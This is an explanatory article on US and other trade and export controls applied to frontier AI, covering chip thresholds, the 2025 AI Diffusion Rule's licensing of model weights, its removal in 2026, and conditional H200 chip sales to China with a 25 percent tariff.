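# Frontier AI under trade and technology controls

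## How trade and technology controls work and where AI fits

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. They cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and semiconductors. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2025, governments have begun to apply the same tools to AI models and to the use of models and chips over the internet.

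A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is the product of a long supply chain. Specialised machines etch circuits onto silicon to make chips. A developer links thousands of those chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months to train a model. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers use the model over the internet. A government can intervene at any point in this chain, but the machines, chips, weights and API access differ considerably in how easily officials can track them and how easily others can copy them.

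### The parts of an export control

When an American company wants to sell 500 AI chips to a university abroad, its lawyers first look for an entry on the government's control list that describes the chip. Entries usually set a technical threshold, such as a chip's speed, so that only the most powerful versions of a product are controlled. The lawyers then check the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. They also check the end user, the organisation that will finally have the chips, against lists of people and companies that the government regards as a threat. Finally, they check the end use, because exports for some activities, such as designing missiles, need a licence even if the item is unremarkable and the buyer is on no list.

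If any of these checks shows that the sale needs a licence, which is a permit for a particular transaction, the company must apply for one unless a published exception applies. Officials then decide under a review policy, which sets in advance how favourably they will treat applications of that kind. The policy may be case-by-case review, in which they weigh the facts of the sale, or a presumption of denial, in which they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. A licence requirement is therefore less strict than a ban, although a presumption of denial comes close to one. A government can also loosen or tighten a control without changing the list, by changing the review policy or the licence conditions.

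### United States export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, is the basis for current US dual-use controls. The Act, now the *Export Control Reform* chapter of the United States Code (2019), defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, and technology as information, tangible or intangible, needed to develop, produce or use an item. Exporting includes sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so uploads count as well as physical shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can keep lists of controlled items and of threatening foreign persons and end uses, and can require licences, attach conditions to them and revoke them.

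Congress directed officials to use controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy. It also stated in the Act that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that one country's controls on items widely available elsewhere are generally less effective. The Secretary must keep a procedure for judging whether foreign substitutes are good enough and plentiful enough to make a US control ineffective. These cautions about foreign supply apply more strongly to AI models than to chips, because developers in several countries publish capable models while very few factories can make the most advanced chips.

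The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect. BIS has issued its main chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect immediately or within days, with public comment afterwards.

Every entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A first digit of 4 stands for computers, and the letters B, D and E stand for production equipment, software and technology, respectively. When the Bureau of Industry and Security first listed the weights of certain closed AI models in January 2025, it classified them as computer technology under the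 number 4E091.

The text of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shows the parts of an entry: a technical description, the reasons for control (here regional stability and anti-terrorism), a table of destinations and a list of licence exceptions. The description has three tiers. The most powerful chips needed a licence worldwide, and mid-range chips needed one for several groups of countries of concern. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, needed one for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS has since revised the table. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the November 2026 rule, the requirement for advanced chips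 now covers the groups of concern and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion in those five countries for buyers headquartered in the United States. The same rule removed 4E091.

Technology can count as an export without leaving the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, which defines the term for the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code (the text that programmers write) to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs, so a foreign employee can use a finished program without a release taking place. *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, lists a look at plans, a conversation and hands-on training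 as examples of a release. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because people who work in a laboratory learn what goes on there. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees. It matters a good deal to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

**Is-informed letters.** BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. The company then needs a licence for the exports the letter describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October chip rule, contains a typical clause. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory, a senior official may notify the exporter orally but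 must follow up in writing within two working days.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and says they often precede public restrictions. BIS does not publish them. The article ties the power to issue them to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The statute's paragraph on individual notices has no such limit, but the is-informed clauses in the EAR generally apply to a particular end use or end user. A letter's reach therefore depends on the clause that BIS invokes, which outsiders may never learn. This mattered in practice in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic took two Claude models offline after a government order that the article says most likely rested on this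 Act.

**The foreign direct product rule.** US companies design many of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a chip that goes from Taiwan to Shenzhen never touches American soil. BIS reaches it through its technological ancestry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contain several versions of the test. The version for advanced computing, in the text of November 2024, has two steps:

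- The product. The foreign-made chip must be on the list of advanced computing items. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.
- The destination. The seller must have "knowledge" that the chip is going to a country in one of the groups of concern, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

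A chip that meets both conditions becomes "subject to the EAR", and its seller must then determine whether the item, destination, end user or end use triggers a licence requirement. A Taiwanese factory can therefore need a US licence to supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, though neither party is American. American design software and production tools are so common in advanced chipmaking that the first step covers nearly all leading chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this reach in the 2022 rule by saying that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States, where conventional controls would miss them.

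The **Entity List** names foreign companies, institutes and other organisations that BIS and its partner departments have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, have acted or may well act against US national security or foreign policy interests. Exports to a listed organisation can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including items that would otherwise need none. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. It added China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015, after the university used US processors to build two TianHe supercomputers that US officials believed were used for work on nuclear explosives.

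### Other trade and technology tools

Export law covers what leaves a country. China has two export regimes, a control list for dual-use items and the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export for know-how. Through investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies or, as the United States began to do with Executive Order 14105 in 2023, domestic investors' stakes in foreign technology. A tariff is a tax on imports, which raises the price of a foreign chip or server but doesn't restrict who can buy it.

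These tools overlap because a buyer who cannot license a technology may try to purchase the company that owns it. In the 2018 Act, Congress therefore called export controls a critical element of the policies behind US screening of foreign investment. It also asked for a regular process to identify critical technologies and regulate their release, whatever the form of the deal.

### The October 2022 chip controls

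On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined most of these instruments in one package to restrict China's access to advanced computing, citing weapons design, military modernisation and surveillance. It created the classifications 3A090 for powerful chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them and 3B090 for certain chipmaking machines, and it set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to goods made abroad, and a revised third rule applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS also controlled supplies to factories in China that make advanced chips. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists the thresholds, such as 16 or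 14 nanometres and below for logic chips with non-planar transistors. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinationals were reviewed case by case. Later AI rules borrowed much of this design, especially its combination of technical thresholds, country groups and jurisdiction over foreign-made goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated its 2022 rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which responded to public comments. Some comments argued that China would develop advanced chips anyway, more slowly and at greater cost, and that the rule had already helped Chinese suppliers. Critics have raised the same objection to every later control. BIS conceded that Chinese firms might try to fill the gaps, but said it had picked "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations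 need and that China does not make. This is a sound reason to control an item only as long as it remains true, so the argument for a chip control weakens as Chinese substitutes improve.

### Measuring chips and training runs

A threshold needs a unit. In 2022 BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the line at 4,800 for chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Exporters complained that nobody had defined an "operation". BIS agreed, and in 2023 it replaced the figure with total processing performance (TPP):

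TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second) × (bit length), added up over all processing units on the chip.

A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Neural network computation consists mostly of these steps. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the first two terms together usually match the speed on a datasheet.

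Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is an example. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the SXM version, but according to its datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and the speed without it is half as high. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, documentation for a research computing cluster, has the same correction. BIS counts only dense calculation, which doesn't use the shortcut, so the relevant speed is about 989 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. Where precisions give different results, BIS uses the highest, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different one.

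BIS pairs TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls in the top tier if its density reaches 5.92. Without the density threshold, a buyer could assemble the same power from more small chips. TPP also adds up across machines, so a data centre with 1,000 H100s has about 15.8 million. But TPP is a theoretical peak and does not measure memory or the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a chip trains a large model. The separate tier for high-bandwidth memory partly makes up for this.

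TPP describes hardware. For a model, regulators use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. The standard estimate for today's language models is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers in the weights, and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any given token. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP.

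The number and speed of a data centre's chips determine how long it takes to reach a given amount of training compute. If H100s sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, 30,000 of them need a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, because better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and the simple formula leaves out most of the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. It is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

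### Chips, machines, weights and access

Customs law developed around shipments of physical goods. Governments have tried to control four things in AI, two of which fit that tradition.

| Object | Can officials count it? | Can the holder copy it? | Can customs inspect it? | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Yes, by unit and by TPP | Only with an advanced factory | Yes | Rarely, after delivery |
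| Chipmaking machine | Yes, and there are few of them | Only after years of engineering | Yes | In part, by ending repairs and spare parts |
| Model weights | Hardly, since all copies are alike | Yes, in minutes and almost free | No | No |
| Access to a running model | Yes, by account and amount of use | Not the model, but outputs can train another | No | Yes, at once |

Chips suit a licensing system well. According to the copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile, a trade-data website, had checked in August 2026, an application for advanced AI chips must include a purchase order and the total TPP, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Officials cannot so easily see where the chips go afterwards. The Act covers re-exports to a third country and changes of user within one country, but someone has to notice them. Chipmaking machines are easier to follow because they are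 large and need constant upkeep. The October 2022 rule made use of that need for upkeep by requiring licences for parts bound for advanced Chinese factories and for the support that Americans give those factories, so a machine already installed could lose expert help.

Weights are different because they are easy to move and copy. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a fast 10-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. A licence for "one copy" would mean little because the recipient could secretly make more. A government also cannot recover weights once someone has stolen or published them. Controls on weights therefore depend on the developer's computer security, with almost no role for customs officers, and work only until someone makes the first unauthorised copy.

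Customers with access to a model can use it without receiving its weights. The provider can see each account, set limits and cut off a customer, so a government can recall access in a way that it cannot recall chips or weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied to access. Customers are hard to identify because they can hide their location or buy through a reseller. They may also train their own model on the answers they save, a practice called distillation, and cutting off the account does not undo that.

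A government can therefore control chips, weights or access, and the United States has tried all three, starting with chips in October 2022, then weights in January 2025 and access in 2026. Access can mean the use of chips as well as models. A Chinese company that cannot import H100s could still rent them in a foreign data centre and train a model there, without any shipment to China that would trigger the older controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on this in November 2026. In the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS presented the rule as a way to bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI.) The licence requirement still applies to the chips, but it now depends partly on whom the data centre serves,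 which the hardware supplier has to find out from its customer.

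## The AI Diffusion Rule and the first US licence requirement for model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and, for the first time, applied the same requirement to the weights of certain AI models. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of the text. No later US rule has listed model weights.

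### The entry for model weights

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's architecture and code are often public, or a competitor can work them out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with tasks such as making a biological weapon.

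The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular purpose, but not collecting and preparing data. BIS acknowledged that training compute was only a stand-in for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. China's draft export controls later used the same figure.

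The threshold could also rise. A note to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on a range of common benchmarks. In effect, the entry covered a closed model only if:

training compute ≥ the larger of 10^26 and C(open),

where C(open) is the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would drop off the list. The nationality of the open model's developer made no difference, so a Chinese company could have freed an American model from US control by publishing a better one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

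Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open-weight models less capable than the best closed ones. It also decided that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies use them to build products such as translation tools. A developer could train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of C(open), whichever was higher, without bringing it under the control.

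Under the exemption, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Poland could have published them to the whole world without one. BIS was relying on the leading developers' commercial interest in keeping their best weights secret.

### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every destination, but the rule treated recipients very differently depending on where they were headquartered. It listed the United States and 18 partners: ten European Union members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it had picked places with measures against diversion (passing goods on to a forbidden user) and with companies likely to use AI in ways that served common interests.

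A company could receive controlled weights without a licence if it and its ultimate parent both had their headquarters in places on the partner list, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It could store the weights elsewhere, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for recipients headquartered anywhere else. The rule's introduction at one point describes that presumption as applying to every application, but the regulation itself limits it to recipients from outside the partner list.

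Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the exception's security conditions. An outside assessor had to certify the data centre each year against a demanding federal security standard. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet staff and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country.

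Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface could use it. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second. A busy commercial service sends out text much faster than that, so the interface requirement would have covered the main connection of almost any popular model.

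BIS placed no new restriction on API access. It also exempted the permanent, regular employees of companies based in partner countries from the deemed export rule for weights. Without this exemption, an American laboratory might have needed a licence before a Chinese or Indian researcher on its staff could work with its newest model.

### Models trained abroad and in the cloud

A control on American weights alone would have encouraged developers to train elsewhere, so BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. If the chips or servers in a foreign data centre were subject to US export rules, so were the weights of any 4E091 model trained there, even after additional training on other chips. Because earlier rules already covered nearly all leading chips, the new rule covered nearly every closed model large enough to fall under 4E091.

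A company in the United Arab Emirates that had trained such a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to store a copy in Kenya, even if no American had taken part in the training or the transfer. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

A foreign customer can also rent chips from a cloud company in the United States, train a model there and send the weights home. To address this, BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a company to ask questions before it goes ahead. The red flag applied when a cloud provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered outside the partner list, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the customer was a US subsidiary. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.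 A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

### Chips and country allocations

The rule also controlled the chips needed to train such models. Earlier US controls had kept even small numbers of advanced chips from particular countries, whereas this one was meant to limit large clusters almost everywhere. It divided countries into three groups. Companies based and located in partner countries could buy the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states, were subject to quotas.

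Each country in that last group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for each Nvidia H100, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

BIS would presume approval for licence applications until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips could have its allocation doubled. Any one buyer outside the arms-embargoed group could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence after giving a certificate. Universities and ordinary businesses would mostly have stayed within that limit.

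BIS said the allocation would let countries develop any model "short of the frontier". However, 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so a country that put its whole allocation in one data centre could have trained a model that reached the 4E091 threshold. The allocation would have kept that country behind the leading developers only as long as they kept moving to much larger clusters, as BIS expected them to do.

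### The two data centre authorisations

Large operators could avoid the country allocations by becoming a "validated end user", a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule offered two versions of this status.

The universal authorisation was for companies based in partner countries, including the big American cloud providers. With one approval they could build data centres anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided that they kept within limits on where they put their total AI computing power:

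- no more than 25 percent outside the partner countries,
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them, and
- for US companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of these could have been outside the partner countries, with at most 70,000 in any one non-partner country, so the company would have needed at least four such countries to use the full 25 percent. Because the limits were percentages, a company that built more at home could also have built more abroad.

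The national authorisation was open to companies based anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Each approval covered a single country and carried a preset ceiling that rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the ceilings about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

| Route to the chips | Limit applies to | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
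|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | One buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | One country, 2025 to 2027 | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

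The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of answers for companies, confirms that chips sent to authorised companies did not count against the country's allocation. By 2027 a single authorised company could have held more than six times its host country's allocation, and several such companies could have operated in the same country. The allocation of 50,000 chips therefore limited unvetted buyers, but it limited countries much less than it first appears.

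To get the larger quantities, companies had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, meet the security standards and stop depending on advanced chips from China. They also needed permission to train a 4E091 model outside the partner countries or for a customer based outside them, but not to serve a finished model to customers.

### What a developer would have had to do

An American company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would first have added up all the model's training, including fine-tuning, and compared the total with that of the best published model. It could then have asked BIS for a ruling or classified the model itself, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

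If 4E091 applied, the developer would have had to establish where every copy of the weights was and who held it. Copies on its own servers in Virginia would have needed no licence. Under the exception, it could also have kept copies in Frankfurt, or in an American-owned data centre in Warsaw, if the buildings, networks and staff met the security conditions. Putting the weights on a Polish bank's own machines would have required a licence that BIS would probably have refused, though the bank could have used the model through an API. The developer would also have had to assess visiting researchers and others who were not regular employees separately, and to keep records of its use of the exception.

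For a company that sold only API access from servers in the United States and partner countries, compliance would mostly have meant security work, some of which it had reason to do anyway. The rule would have changed more for a developer that wanted to train abroad, which could not have trained its next frontier model in the Gulf, even at an authorised data centre, without asking BIS first.

### The arguments over the rule

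BIS based its case on the risk of diversion. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips, so they could evade a requirement that applied only to some destinations. The risk was greater with weights, since a single theft could give a terrorist group or a hostile state permanent use of a model. BIS also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread. It accepted that an outright ban would do harm, because foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American ones missed, and US developers might need large data centres abroad to stay ahead.

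Chip companies objected that the rule put licences and quotas on sales to countries that posed little threat. Nvidia argued in January 2025 that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer, and that some of the technology it covered was already common in ordinary computers. The exception for small orders partly addressed this complaint, and another exception protected factories that assemble or store chips. Neither helped suppliers whose customers wanted large clusters in countries under quota. The rule would have given those customers a reason to switch to Chinese chips if these became good and plentiful enough.

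The limits on location were the main difficulty for cloud companies. A provider normally builds where it finds customers, electricity and land, and the percentages would have made it balance each new site against its holdings everywhere else. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that customers outside the partner list would doubt whether they could get enough American computing power and would look to China. It asked the new administration to keep the security standards and drop the numerical caps. BIS answered that the universal authorisation replaced a long series of licences with one approval, and that the caps kept the largest clusters in safer places. The security standards already deal with theft and misuse directly, so the case for the caps depends largely on whether the United States should also try to keep most of the world's AI computing power at home or with close partners.

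Allied governments objected to the partner list. It included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out 19 of NATO's 32. The European Commission said in January 2025 that it was concerned about restricted access for some member states and that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. The division was awkward for a single market, because a Polish company with a data centre in Germany counted as Polish and could not use the exception open to its German competitors. Countries could qualify for a larger allocation through government assurances, but none had done so when the rule appeared. The list was probably the rule's weakest part, since BIS gave general criteria for it but did not explain why any particular ally had failed them.

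These objections were mostly about chips. The weights control affected fewer companies and did not restrict API access, their main business. Its weakness was that foreign developers could supply similar models, a problem Congress had warned about for export controls in general. The rising threshold allowed for this, but it meant the control might have covered fewer models each time a strong open model appeared.

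### Non-enforcement and removal

The compliance date fell under a new administration. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would neither enforce nor keep the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. Kharon, a risk-analysis company, reported that BIS had called the requirements "burdensome". Morrison Foerster wrote that Commerce's decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. In an update to its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the firm added that BIS had promised a formal notice and a replacement rule.

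Neither came for a year and a half, during which the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. BIS tried to act sooner, sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published plans had described that rule as a partial repeal, to be followed by a simpler framework.

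The delay left room for doubt about whether exporters needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule removed the most powerful chips from one clause on such subsidiaries because its own worldwide requirement covered them, but BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that the 2023 requirement still applied wherever the subsidiary was (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted in mid-2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations.

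The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and introduced new controls on the remote use of chips. It removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, several of the licence exceptions and 4E091. As Morrison Foerster point out, the Bureau kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An advanced chip made abroad with American technology is therefore subject to US export rules wherever it is going, even if its seller needs no licence.

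The US control list still has entries for advanced chips, the computers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, but none for model weights. An American company that wants to give a bank in Warsaw a copy of its most capable closed model no longer faces a licence requirement based on the compute used to train it. Developers must still consider the general rules on forbidden users and uses, such as the Entity List, before sending unpublished weights abroad, and BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

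## Chip sales on conditions: H200 licences for China and the American AI Exports Program

While the AI Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, the Trump administration began to treat AI technology as a product to sell abroad under conditions. In July 2025 it created the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries packages of American chips, models and software with government support. In January 2026 it created a way for Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell older AI chips to Chinese companies, subject to conditions and a 25 percent tariff.

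The China policy grew out of a dispute over the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December President Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and that the government would take 25 percent.

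### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A chip qualifies if it has both:

- a TPP of less than 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

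DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters most when a chip runs a trained model, because the chip reads the weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text. The H200 calculates no faster than the older H100 but has more memory and reads it faster.

| Chip | TPP (approximate) | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
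| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the first limit just above AMD's chip. It also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China that came just under the limits.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing but not for the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia.

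### The conditions

An exporter must show that its sales to China stay below half of its American sales of the same chip, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

For a single chip model, this is the same as counting units. If Nvidia had supplied one million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. It could not send China any model that nobody in the United States had bought.

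The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to meet if applied literally, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H200, uses closely related production processes for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. When Blackwell chips are scarce, almost any new H200 production could take capacity from an American customer, though selling H200s already in stock would not.

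Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to a military or weapons user or to a company on the Entity List, and the buyer may not give such users remote access to them. The buyer must describe how it checks its customers and secures its buildings. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

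BIS also requires buyers that rent out the chips, and their cloud customers, to get its agreement before transferring model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from training one of its Qwen models on licensed H200s and publishing the weights, though the rule does not mention publication. BIS would also find it very hard to prove which chips had been used to train a particular model.

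Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications of every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample of its choosing. The test guards against a seller exporting a faster chip as an H200, but it can't show who will use the chips after delivery, and BIS depends on the buyer's own checks for that.

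### The 25 percent tariff

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the licensing rule favours only chips exported from the United States, so a chip bound for China first has to enter the United States. Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026 in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

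The duty is 25 percent of the chip's value. According to *Section 232 Import Duties*, a guide by the customs broker Willson International, it applies to imports from every country, but only to products within two narrow technical ranges. The first, a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000, fits the H200. The second, a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, fits the MI325X. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

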